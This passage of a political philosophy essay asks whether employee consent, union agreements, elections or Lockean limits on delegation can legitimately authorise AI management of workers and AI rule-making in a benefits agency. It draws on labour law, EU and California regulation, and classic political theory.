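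Anderson answers the argument from consent by saying that workers hardly ever negotiate their employer's authority, because the law supplies most of it by default. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason or for none, unless the contract says otherwise. Anderson compares this to marriage under coverture, when a woman could choose whether and whom to marry, but the law set the power her husband would have. She is equally unimpressed by the right to quit, and remarks that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

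Defenders of freedom of contract think this exaggerates the employer's power. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a boss who tells an employee to type a letter has no more authority over her than a shopper has over a grocer when asking for tuna instead of bread, because either side can stop dealing with the other. In a comment printed in Anderson's book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that firms compete for workers, so a firm that treats its staff badly has to pay them more or keep replacing them.

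In the warehouse example, nobody whose alternative is worth 0 will take the AI-managed job at a wage of 100. The company has to offer at least 110, and it would have to offer 150 to make a packer as well off as she was under the human manager. If the system earns the company more than an extra 50 per worker, the company can pay 150 and still gain. Both sides might then be happy to agree to the change.

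But competition only guarantees that recruits get slightly more than their next-best option, so they might get 111 rather than 150. Existing staff get a rise only if the company fears losing them. Someone who has worked in one warehouse for ten years, with children at the school nearby, gives up far more by leaving than a shopper who switches grocers. A company with an AI system that predicts resignations well could push her almost to the point of leaving. And if every rival has automated too, competition may still raise her wages, but she can no longer get a human manager by moving to one of them. Alchian and Demsetz's reply therefore fits the recruit with two offers, but Anderson's description is closer to the truth for most of the people who received the memo.

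### When an employer asks permission

European privacy regulators also doubt that employees can consent freely. In *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, explains what counts as consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Because employees depend on their employer, the board thinks they are unlikely to be able to refuse a request, such as one for workplace cameras, without fearing the consequences. It has the same worry about future employees. It thinks staff can consent freely only in exceptional cases, when refusing has no adverse consequences. It gives the example of a film crew working in part of an office, where anyone who doesn't want to appear in the background gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. The board is just as doubtful about consent given to public authorities,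 which would include the benefits agency. It also says that consent should be reversible.

In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a PwC company €150,000, partly for giving employees the false impression that it relied on their consent to process their data. The authority held that consent in employment "cannot be regarded as freely given due to the clear imbalance between the parties", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It said other legal grounds fitted the processing better: performing the employment contracts, complying with legal obligations, and the company's legitimate interest in running smoothly.

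European law still lets employees make binding agreements with their employers. The employment contract is one of the grounds on the authority's list, and it is itself an agreement between the same unequal parties. The packer's signature can therefore create a contract, even though it can't permit a camera. Under the GDPR, a person must be able to refuse consent without losing anything and withdraw it later. A contract is a bargain, so refusing it always means losing whatever the other side was offering.

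Morally, the guidelines imply only that if staff can't freely refuse a camera, the board of the warehouse company gains little by having them tick a box to accept the AI system after they have joined. The guidelines don't settle whether a recruit accepted the system by taking the job, and neither do the other legal grounds. A legitimate interest may permit the company to process the packer's shift data without asking her, but it doesn't oblige her to follow the instructions the software derives from it.

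### Finding out before or afterwards

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or dismiss workers. ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that a European Commission study estimated that 42% of EU workers were under algorithmic management and expected the share to reach 55.5% within five years. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 survey that also gives a figure of 42%, but for the share of small and mid-sized firms that use AI or algorithmic management. Both figures may include a good deal of ordinary scheduling software, which is very different from what the board has installed.

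In December 2025 the European Parliament voted by 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on algorithmic management at work. Its *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) calls for human oversight of every decision that these systems take or support. Humans would always make decisions on hiring, dismissal and pay. Employers would also have to tell workers about a system in writing, before it substantially changes their conditions and by their first working day. That is too late for a recruit, who has already signed and has probably left her old job. If the employer told her with the job offer, her signature would count for much more as consent to being managed by AI.

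The European Commission has been preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may contain such rules. It consulted unions and employers from 20 July to 28 September 2026, with algorithmic management as one of five topics (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). At the end of August, it hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several (Angene, *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). No proposal had appeared by early December. Finunions, the Finnish unions' EU office, gives 15 December as the expected date (*Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun*, 2026).

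Germany's main employers' association, BDA, opposes new rules for AI in the workplace. In *AI at work* (2026) it argues that the GDPR, the EU's AI Act and health and safety law already cover it, often more than once, and that companies have used software to schedule shifts and allocate tasks for decades. It says new duties would burden these practices and slow the spread of AI, which only 37% of German companies have adopted. This is Himmelreich's argument from continuity again. It holds for the shift-planning software a supermarket bought in 2005, but is less persuasive for a system that makes its own choices across the whole range of management decisions.

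Existing law also protects workers less than BDA suggests. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Pape points out that the AI Act requires employers only to inform workers before using a high-risk system and to ensure human oversight. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), an Oxford policy brief, finds that workplace law largely fails to address the harms of algorithmic management.

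People who find delivery or taxi work through apps have stronger rights on paper. The EU's Platform Work Directive entitles them to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. On that day the Commission was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Greece's bill was still in parliament the day before the deadline, according to Newpost's *Εργασία στις πλατφόρμες* (2026). The directive wouldn't help the packer, because she works for an ordinary company.

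California has gone further on dismissal. In 2025 its legislature passed SB 7, a "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have made employers notify applicants and workers when they used AI in decisions about them, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting, HR Dive reports, to "unfocused notification requirements" that would cover even innocuous tools. On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower bill, SB 947. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the result with evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews, and the employer must discard the result if the reviewer can't, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

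SB 947 dropped the requirement for advance notice. Employers have to tell a worker about the system only when they discipline or dismiss her, and she can't have agreed to a system she first hears about in her dismissal letter. So the law protects workers from some bad decisions, but it doesn't make AI management more consensual or require human review of rosters or pay. It does make the irreversible version of the company case harder to reach, because the company has to keep people who can judge a dismissal.

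How much the reviewer adds will depend on whether she ever disagrees with the system. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that Amazon dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year at a Baltimore warehouse with about 2,500 full-time staff. The company's lawyer had written that its system generated terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it.

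### Bargaining as a group

A single packer who refuses the system loses her job, but if all the packers refuse together, the company has to negotiate. Their union can hire someone who understands the software, hold out for changes and reopen the agreement when it expires. Collective bargaining therefore removes much of what is wrong with individual consent. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to cover both the introduction of these systems and their design, because workers have no real influence if the company tells them about a system shortly before installing it. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. That is a good reason for companies to consult workers, but being consulted doesn't mean the workers have agreed.

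German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger position. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology for monitoring staff, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council's agreement looks a lot like consent, but a compromise imposed by the board doesn't, however sensible it is.

A union could ask for higher pay or a narrower range. If the tasks cost each packer 110, a wage of 130 leaves them 20 ahead. So does the old wage of 100 if limits, such as a maximum picking rate and two weeks' notice of shifts, keep the cost down to 80. The limits are probably the better deal, because a system that goes as far as it is allowed will go only as far as the agreement permits, and the packers can know the worst it can do to them without understanding the model.

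BDA also wants collective agreements to take precedence over further EU legislation. California allows something similar on a small scale. A collective agreement can exempt workers from SB 947 if it expressly waives the law, guarantees certain pay and conditions, and provides some protection against AI oversight. It is reasonable to let a union trade away a protection that an individual might give up under pressure. But a union bargains better if its members keep some legal protection when talks fail, so replacing the law with agreements could lead to weaker agreements. It would also not help workers who have no agreement. EU countries must draw up plans to promote bargaining if agreements cover less than 80% of their workers, so even a country that meets this threshold may have up to one worker in five without an agreement.

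Unions also need to know what they are bargaining over. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the GDPR to get access to their data. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. BDA supports the Omnibus as a simplification.

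Timing matters at least as much. Once the handover is irreversible, a union can still bargain over pay and limits, but it can't credibly refuse AI management, because its members would lose their jobs if the warehouse went back to human managers. To keep the option of refusing, the union would need an agreement that expires after a few years and obliges the company to retain enough managers to run the warehouse without the system.

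Suppose the union gets all this, 60% of the packers vote for the agreement, and the packer votes against it. If she joined the union, she may have accepted in advance that its decisions would bind her. But in the United States, a union with majority support bargains for everyone in the workplace unit, including people who never joined and never wanted it. If she is one of them, the agreement binds her only if a majority can commit the people it outvotes. An elected government relies on the same assumption when it automates the benefits of people who voted against it.

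## Does voting authorise government automation?

Suppose the government had promised in its manifesto to automate the benefits agency, and then won a free election. A minister could say that the claimant agreed to the system by taking part in the election. The minister could also say that the claimant's agreement doesn't matter, because a fair vote settles a question for everyone, including those who voted the other way. The two defences need separate tests, because majority rule might bind the claimant even if she never agreed to anything.

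### Voting as consent

The political theorist John Plamenatz thought that everyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. In an example that Simmons quotes, he said it would be odd to deny that someone who voted for Smith consented to Smith's holding office. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Steinberger holds a similar view and also counts calling the fire brigade or using a public library as active participation in the state.

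The claim that losing voters should accept the result has some appeal. If four friends vote on where to eat, and one votes for noodles but refuses to come when pizza wins, the others can fairly ask why she voted. The philosopher Peter Singer similarly asked what the point of an election would be if nobody accepted the result.

But the friend could have said at the start that she would rather eat at home, whereas the claimant will live under the system whether she votes or not. In another book, *Man and Society*, Plamenatz wrote that people give "indirect consent" by voting or by abstaining, which leaves them no way to withhold it. Jeremy Bentham had already mocked this sort of argument. When an English judge praised laws that had the "virtual consent" of the whole kingdom, Bentham imagined a sultan of Morocco reassuring his subjects that their virtual representative, the sultan himself, made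 all their laws.

Simmons thinks Plamenatz confused approving of a candidate with giving consent. He suggests that the average person votes with little awareness of taking part in anything and no intention of consenting. Nobody tells voters that their ballots will count as consent, so voting fails his conditions for tacit consent. A printed warning on the ballot would not help much, because people would then have to accept the system in order to vote against it.

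Davis reads Locke as finding express consent mainly in seeking to vote, rather than in voting itself. Registering is a deliberate step, but people register in order to have a say, and where the state registers them automatically, they don't take that step at all.

The American anarchist Lysander Spooner, in *No Treason* (1870), went much further than Simmons. He estimated that the law let one American in six vote and that two thirds of those usually did, so at most about a ninth of the population could have pledged anything by voting. Even they, he argued, pledged themselves only for the term they voted on, and those who backed losing candidates had, if anything, voted against the government. Many voters were also acting in self-defence. A man who lives under a government he can't resist, and sees others using the ballot against him, will use it too, just as a man forced into battle will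 fight.

Spooner also argued that because ballots are secret, nobody can show who consented. This argument is weaker, since people can consent without leaving proof. His point about self-defence is much stronger, and it applies to the claimant. If she votes for the opposition in the hope of keeping her caseworker, and the opposition loses, it would be perverse to treat her vote as agreement to lose him. Spooner's point about terms would apply even if she had voted for the government, because a vote for a five-year parliament can't be consent to a permanent handover.

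Consent could also mean something weaker than a binding commitment. In *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, Ramelet (2020) treats it as a citizen's inner acceptance of the power over her, and argues that even this can't be inferred from a vote. Many French voters said they chose Emmanuel Macron in 2017 only to keep out Marine Le Pen. Many Brazilians said they voted for Jair Bolsonaro in 2018 because they hoped for safer streets, though they condemned other positions he held. Ramelet says one has to ask voters to learn what they accepted.

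### One ballot, many questions

A ballot in a general election covers benefits, taxes, hospitals and many other issues at once. Suppose there are only three issues and five voters, and each voter picks the party she agrees with on most issues. The table shows what each voter thinks of the government party's policies.

| Voter | Automating benefits | Taxes | Hospitals | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
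| 1 | Against | For | For | Government |
| 2 | For | Against | For | Government |
| 3 | For | For | Against | Government |
| 4 | Against | Against | Against | Opposition |
| 5 | Against | Against | Against | Opposition |
| Total | 3–2 against | 3–2 against | 3–2 against | Government wins 3–2 |

A government can win an election even if most voters oppose it on automation and on every other issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. It doesn't happen in every election, but because it can happen, winning a majority doesn't show that most voters supported a promise in the manifesto. If the manifesto never mentioned automation, the result is even weaker evidence that voters support it.

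In real elections, some issues also count for far more than others. Democrats won the November 2026 American midterms by wide margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the things that drove votes, at 1%. Yet when asked in the poll which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

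If the 1% figure is right, AI had very little influence on the election. Even if all those voters had switched from the winner to the loser, the margin would have moved by only two points. A government with a comfortable lead could automate against the wishes of most voters and lose few votes over it at the next election.

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll, by contrast, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, since a voter can count AI among several major factors and still say the cost of living decided her vote.

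Even on the higher figure, a vote for a candidate was a poor way to give instructions about AI. Data centre regulation was not on most ballots, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had tough positions on it in their platforms. A Texan who wanted fewer data centres and one who cared only about schools could cast the same vote for governor, and neither was voting on whether software should decide benefit claims.

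Some towns did get to vote on a specific question. In February, the council of Wilmington, Ohio, approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and in November voters overturned all four with about 80% of the vote (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centres that day, and the side favouring restrictions won 46.

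Lundry thinks the voters were worried more about their bills than about the technology. That would matter a great deal if we were looking for consent, which depends on what each person meant. But Wilmington's council doesn't need to know why people voted to overturn the rezonings.

### Equal influence

Why should the residents who lost in Wilmington, or a claimant who voted against the agency's system, have to accept the result? Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff answer with an argument about equality, which Stone and Mittelstadt apply to automated decisions. People who live together need common rules, and some will dislike whatever rules they get, so being constrained is not a special grievance. Citizens do have a grievance if others have more power to decide than they do, because that puts some people above the rest. If every citizen has the same capacity to affect the outcome, nobody is above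 anybody else, and losing a vote does not mean being ruled by superiors.

This argument doesn't need anyone's consent, but on its own it supports only the winners' legitimacy. To show that the claimant also has a duty to comply, one could add that ignoring the result would give her own judgement more weight than everyone else's. That seems a fair criticism of someone who falsifies her claim because she thinks the rules are too strict.

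Elected representatives have more influence than the people who elect them. Stone and Mittelstadt answer, following Kolodny, that voters should choose their representatives in free elections, on clear policy proposals and with enough information to judge them, and should be able to contest what those representatives do afterwards. They also don't expect voters to design software. Parliaments authorise insurers to sell policies, and set rules on capital and discrimination, without fixing anyone's premium. Parliaments could authorise automated systems in the same way and leave the technical choices to experts.

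The pair qualify their support for this approach because rich and well-connected citizens have more influence in every actual democracy. They treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a somewhat unequal process can still confer some legitimacy, while a very unequal one confers none.

Benefit claimants are a hard case even if every vote counts equally. Suppose they make up 10% of voters and all oppose the system, while 60% of everyone else supports it. The system wins by 54% to 46%, and most of the people who voted for it will never have to use it. Foreign residents who claim benefits may have had no vote, so equal influence can't explain why they should accept the result. For claimants who are citizens, the argument from equal influence has some force if they can win allies and try again, but it is much weaker if the same majority outvotes them every time on matters that affect only them.

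### An AI that knows what everyone wants

Perhaps an AI could take everyone's views into account more equally than an election does. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed single-issue legislatures, in each of which about 300 people chosen by lot would deal with a subject such as farming or tax for three years. Bribing a member would achieve little, because she would have little power and would soon leave office. Guerrero expects such bodies to follow public opinion more closely than elected politicians do and to govern better.

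Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that if these two benefits should decide how we make laws, we should be ready to let an AI make them. He imagines an AI called Landru, which learns everyone's views from surveys and social media, weighs them equally and designs better policies than politicians do. At first, politicians adopt its proposals. When one politician departs from its advice and things go badly, the public is outraged, and a referendum lets Landru decide everything from then on.

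Slater concludes that good policies and responsiveness can't be all that matters, though he notes that Guerrero doesn't say they are. People also have reason to want to authorise important decisions themselves. If an assistant orders new furniture without asking, her employer can feel wronged even if he would have ordered the same furniture later. Slater thinks a public similarly loses some of its autonomy when it gets laws it would have chosen but didn't choose. He would allow AI to draft laws as long as the public has a regular say and can learn the reasons for the laws. The AI would have to explain its proposals in terms at least some people understand, so that they can explain them to the rest.

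He rules out a single vote for all time but doesn't say how often the public must vote. The furniture example also raises a difficulty because it has only one employer. If 60% of voters approve Landru's benefit rules, the society may have authorised them, but a claimant who voted no has not. Slater needs something like the equal-influence argument to explain why she should accept the decision. That argument also gives her a reason to object to Landru, because even if the system weighs her opinion equally now, she and her fellow citizens could not vote to correct it if it stopped doing so.

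### What the agency would need

A revocable system that only applies parliament's rules may need no new vote, because the agency already had the power to apply them. If the government wants more than that, parliament should vote on which decisions the system may take, under what rules and with what appeals. Approving a budget line for "modernising services" isn't enough. Ideally, parliament would vote after an election in which the parties had said what they planned.

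That vote should also cover some settings that look technical. A system tuned to pay fewer ineligible people will usually refuse more eligible ones. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss a similar trade-off in tools that predict reoffending, and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. An engineer can tell parliament how many eligible claimants each setting would refuse, but has no special standing to decide how many such refusals are acceptable.

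The comparison with insurers fails once the system writes the rules. An insurer sets premiums within limits that parliament chose, whereas this system would choose the limits. Parliament could vote on each new set of rules, provided its members understood them. (Whether parliament may give up rule-making altogether is a separate question.) Voters and members would need to know how often the system makes mistakes, who suffers from them, and how long it would take to go back to human caseworkers.

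According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), AI systems in the United States now make decisions that can affect tens of millions of people on low incomes, including decisions on food assistance (SNAP), disability payments and enrolment in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. A few states have procedures for approving certain systems, but the Federation finds that too many state leaders decide how to use AI without first deciding whether a system is appropriate at all.

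Legislatures may have voted on some of these systems, and the Federation doesn't trace how each one won approval. But officials who never asked whether to use a system can hardly have put that question to legislators or voters. A legislature may have authorised a programme by creating the benefit and the agency that pays it, but it would be a stretch to read that as a decision to let AI choose who qualifies.

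### When a vote can't change anything

Now suppose the government did everything properly. It published the error rates, parliament passed a detailed law, and 55% of voters approved it in a referendum. Ten years later the caseworkers have gone, and a party wins an election by promising to bring them back. It repeals the law, but nobody is left who can decide a claim.

We can write a voter's influence over the system as *p* × *r*, where *p* is the chance that her vote decides the election and *r* is the chance that the government can carry out the decision. In a fair national vote, *p* is the same for everyone. At the time of the referendum, *r* is close to 1. If *r* falls to 0.5 as staff leave, a voter with the same *p* has about half the influence of a voter in the referendum. Once *r* reaches 0, she has no influence, even if officials count the ballots honestly.

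Ramelet cites a cross-national study by Anderson and colleagues (2005), who found that people on the losing side of an election are less satisfied with their democracy than the winners but don't generally lose faith in it. This seems to hold as long as they think they could win next time. A claimant on the losing side of the referendum can't expect a later vote to undo the agency's system, because winning it would not bring the caseworkers back.

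Citizens having equally little influence over the system doesn't give it authority. The vote was supposed to authorise it by giving them an equal share in the decision, and they no longer have a share. If no human being controls the system, nobody is above the claimant, but that only removes the complaint about being ruled by other people. Influence is also unequal over time, because the voters in the referendum decided how the state would handle claims for decades, and later voters can't decide it even for a year. Living people may be unequal too, if the supplier's engineers can still adjust the system and parliament can only ask them to.

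A majority may legitimately make some permanent changes. Parliaments flood valleys to build dams, and later voters can't get the valleys back, but they can still decide who gets the water, what it costs and whether to build another dam. Irreversibly handing benefits decisions to an AI system takes away choices of that kind, because the system goes on deciding who gets paid and voters can no longer overrule it.

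## What representatives have no power to hand over

A government can win every vote it needs and still have no right to give a power away, just as flatmates can't sell their landlord's building by voting unanimously to do so. There are two old arguments for such a limit on lawmaking. The argument from limited grant is that the people gave their legislature a power to make laws, but no right to pass that power on. The argument from inalienability is that nobody can give away certain kinds of control over their own life, so even the people themselves couldn't agree to lose it.

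Locke makes both arguments within a few pages, so they are easy to confuse. If the only obstacle is that the people gave their representatives limited power, the people can amend the constitution to allow the handover, but no amendment can allow it if the control is inalienable.

### A power to make laws, not legislators

In section 141 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues from limited grant in four steps:

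1. A legislature has no power of its own. The people gave it whatever power it has by a voluntary grant.
2. Someone who holds a power by grant has only what the grant conveyed.
3. The people granted a power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
4. So the legislature can't place the power of making laws in other hands.

Locke prepares for this in section 134, where he says that nothing counts as law without the approval of the legislature the public has chosen. In section 212 he adds that if people whom the public never appointed take over, they "make Laws without Authority", and nobody has a duty to obey them. He thinks the government has then dissolved from within, and the people may set up a new legislature.

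If this is right, and parliament has permanently passed its rule-making to the agency's AI system, the claimant has no duty to obey the system's rules. That is a much stronger complaint than saying parliament chose badly. She may still have to follow the older rules that parliament made itself.

The argument holds even without the step about the grant, which seems to be its weakest because hardly any living citizen granted a legislature anything. Suppose that parliament's authority comes instead from voters' equal influence over who sits there. That authority belongs to a body that voters choose and can replace, so parliament can't transfer it to a system that nobody elected.

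The argument helps the packer less, because the shareholders gave the company's board its powers. If the board has handed over more than it was entitled to, the shareholders have the complaint. The packer's best version of the argument starts from her contract, which gave the company a right to direct her work. She could say that this right didn't allow the company to appoint a permanent replacement for itself.

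### The agencies that already write rules

Legislatures routinely let other people make rules, and few citizens think those rules are void. The US Congress has told the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution standards "requisite to protect the public health", and has told another agency to regulate the airwaves in the public interest. Mortenson and Bagley (2022), replying to critics of their *Delegation at the Founding*, say that legislatures have neither the time nor the expertise to write every detail of complex programmes. If Locke's argument rules out all such delegation, the claimant may also ignore the ordinary regulations that human officials at the benefits agency wrote years ago. Most people would take that as a sign that something is wrong with the argument.

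American lawyers have argued about what Locke meant because some judges want to revive the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much legislative power Congress may give away. According to *Against Political Theory in Constitutional Interpretation* (2023), disagreement about a passage in the *Second Treatise* has become central to the debate over whether agencies may make rules at all. Alexander and Prakash write in *Reports of the Nondelegation Doctrine's Death are Greatly Exaggerated* (2003) that most modern readers take the passage to mean that lawmakers can't delegate their power because the people never authorised them to.

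Mortenson and Bagley (2021), in *Delegation at the Founding*, think this is a misreading. They argue that Locke uses "transfer" as property lawyers did, to mean giving something up for good, and "delegate" to mean handing over a power that its owner can supervise and take back. He was writing against defenders of absolute monarchy. Jean Bodin had claimed that a people could give its power to a sovereign as completely as a man gives away his property. Francis Bacon thought that an Act abolishing all future parliaments and giving their authority to the king would be legally valid. On this reading, Locke was denying that anyone could permanently give away political power in this way, and did not object to officials working out the details under a statute that parliament can repeal.

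Their critics aren't persuaded. Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), points out that in section 135 Locke uses "transfer" for the people's original grant to the legislature, which Mortenson and Bagley regard as a delegation. Hamburger, in *Delegating or Divesting?* (2020), relies on section 212, where Locke makes no exception for unauthorised lawmakers whom the legislature could later dismiss. He also describes a debate from 1716, when a Parliament elected for three years extended its own term to seven. A Tory member, John Snell, quoted Locke against the change, even though Parliament could have reversed it before the three years were up.

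None of this evidence is very strong. Wurman's example suggests that Locke used his words loosely, and Snell was an opposition politician looking for arguments to use against his opponents. Mortenson and Bagley explain more convincingly why Locke wrote the passage. But Locke also says there that the people can be bound only by laws that their chosen lawmakers have enacted, which is hard to read as a point about permanent surrender alone. He may not have had matters like pollution standards in mind.

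Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century jurist, found Locke's reasoning decisive, but thought the people could also give their lawmakers a right to transfer their lawmaking power. If he was right, "not to make Legislators" is only what we should assume when a constitution doesn't mention the matter, and a constitution could explicitly permit the transfer.

Wurman also points out that any law giving power to the American president is hard to repeal, because the president can veto the repeal. This practical problem matters more for AI than the meaning of "transfer". With everyone voting, 51 of the 100 senators and 218 of the 435 representatives can give the power away, but taking it back from an unwilling president needs 67 senators and 290 representatives. Congressman John Randolph made this complaint in 1803 about a law that let Thomas Jefferson govern the Louisiana Territory, warning that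 Congress might never get the power back because the president and a small minority in either house could block its return.

Congress can at least override a veto. In the irreversible version of the agency case, parliament can repeal the law by an ordinary vote, but nothing will change because nobody is left to do the work. Mortenson and Bagley say the principle they find in Locke forbids a permanent transfer "without right of reversion or control". Parliament still has the right to take the power back, but it has lost control. Since that right is worth having only if someone can use it, their reading should condemn this handover too.

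### From drafting to switching off

The disagreement about Locke therefore affects only some uses of AI in lawmaking.

| What the AI system does | If Locke bars all delegation of lawmaking | If Locke bars only permanent surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a bill that parliament debates and passes | Permissible | Permissible |
| Writes binding rules under a statute that parliament can repeal | Not permissible | Permissible if parliament supervises it |
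| Amends statutes without a vote | Not permissible | Permissible only if parliament can keep up |
| Makes law, and nobody can switch it off | Not permissible | Not permissible |

A parliament that enacts an AI system's bill without reading it has, in effect, let the system make the law. Drafting seems harmless because most legislators don't write their own bills anyway. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined that the ideal author of a people's laws would be a superior intelligence that understood every human passion and felt none of them, but he insisted that whoever drafts the laws should have no right to enact them. Members who enact what they haven't read undo that separation. A member who reads thirty pages an hour for eight hours a day would need three weeks to read a 5,000-page bill, which a parliament could pass in an afternoon.

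The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries with AI drafting. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in writing, reviewing and amending laws. The Financial Times reported that the system would draw on existing laws, court judgments and government data, and would regularly suggest changes. It also reported that the government expected to make laws 70% faster. That June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

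In both plans the system advises and people decide, so neither reading of Locke gives much reason to object to the AI. He would have objected to the UAE's cabinet, because the public never granted the country's lawmakers their power in his sense. The Federal National Council mostly gives advice, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members and choose who may vote for the others. Since the public made no grant of power, adding an AI adviser doesn't exceed one.

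Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is further from lawmaking than its title suggests. The country's information society agency built it as a chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and the government later raised it to ministerial rank, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). When Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the appointment in September 2025, he said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and free them from corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Awarding contracts under procurement law is more like deciding benefit claims than writing the rules for them, and an elected politician is still responsible for the result, at least formally.

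ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that the agency behind Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. Rama still defended the project at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026 as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The allegations are unproven and concern the agency, but they point to a problem with replacing corruptible ministers with software. People still have to build and maintain the software, and voters may know less about them than about the minister.

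British ministers can already amend statutes without a vote when an Act allows them to. Lawyers call the provisions that grant this power Henry VIII clauses, because in 1539 Parliament gave that king's proclamations the force of law. The American jurist James Kent, in a passage that Hamburger quotes, called the members who did so "a most abject set of slaves". A minister can make only a limited number of amendments in a week, but an AI system with the same power could make many more. Suppose a system changes forty provisions a day and a parliamentary committee can review ten. After 200 working days the committee would be 6,000 provisions behind. Parliament could still reverse any one of them, but it would no longer be supervising the system in any useful sense.

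### What not even the people could agree to

Now suppose the government takes Rutherforth's advice and puts a constitutional amendment to the people, who vote to let the AI system write benefit rules forever. The argument from limited grant no longer applies, because the people have extended the grant. Someone who still objects needs the argument from inalienability.

Locke argues in section 135 of the *Second Treatise* that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life. A legislature has only the combined power that the members of society gave it, so it can't have arbitrary power over them either. In section 23 he applies the same principle to slavery and concludes that a man cannot enslave himself by consent.

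Locke thought we lack this power over ourselves because we belong to God. Section 137 adds an argument that doesn't depend on that belief. People who give a ruler unlimited power disarm themselves and arm him. A man who commands 100,000 others is more dangerous than 100,000 men acting separately, so they would be safer with no government. This shows that agreeing would be foolish, but not that people lack the power to agree.

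Locke's meaning of "arbitrary" also matters, since a benevolent AI system might be neither cruel nor erratic. He contrasts arbitrary power with government by settled, published laws, for the good of the people, under judges they can appeal to. For Locke, power can be absolute without being arbitrary. For example, a sergeant can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, where he will almost certainly die, but can't order him to hand over a penny, because the soldier's money has nothing to do with preserving the army.

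By that standard, a system that applies published benefit rules isn't arbitrary if an independent tribunal can overrule it, even if the staff have little discretion. If the system can rewrite the rules at will and also hears the appeals, its power is arbitrary even if every decision is kind. Locke would say that nobody can judge between the claimant and such a system, just as nobody can judge between an absolute monarch and his subjects.

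Rousseau relies on the nature of willing instead of on God. He says that a people can adopt what a ruler wants today, but can't declare in advance that it will want whatever he wants tomorrow. It can therefore transfer power to someone else, but not its will. In his view, a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people and acquires a master. This argument fits the agency's AI well, because voters could read and approve the rules it has already written, but not its rules for 2045, which nobody knows yet.

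But Rousseau rejects elected parliaments for much the same reason. In his view, any law the people haven't ratified in person is void, and the English are free only while they are electing members of Parliament. Anyone who thinks parliaments can make binding laws has to reject this part of his theory, but the rest is still useful. Voters who choose a parliament also accept laws they haven't seen, but they can replace its members in a few years if they dislike the laws, so they haven't committed themselves indefinitely to wanting whatever its members want.

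In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the law should treat a contract to sell oneself into slavery as void. We usually respect people's choices about their own lives, he says, because we respect their liberty. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of that liberty, so the reason for honouring his choice no longer applies, and he can't appeal to freedom to defend being "free not to be free".

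Mill's argument depends on how much the person gives up. An irreversible operation can still leave the patient free to run her life. The claimant who loses any say over benefit rules can still marry, change jobs and join a church, so the argument doesn't clearly apply to handing over the agency alone. It applies with more force if tax, policing, the courts and employment are also handed over, one sensible reform at a time. The last handover might look no worse than the first, but it would leave people with very little to decide.

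### Hobbes's permanent ruler and Nozick's willing slave

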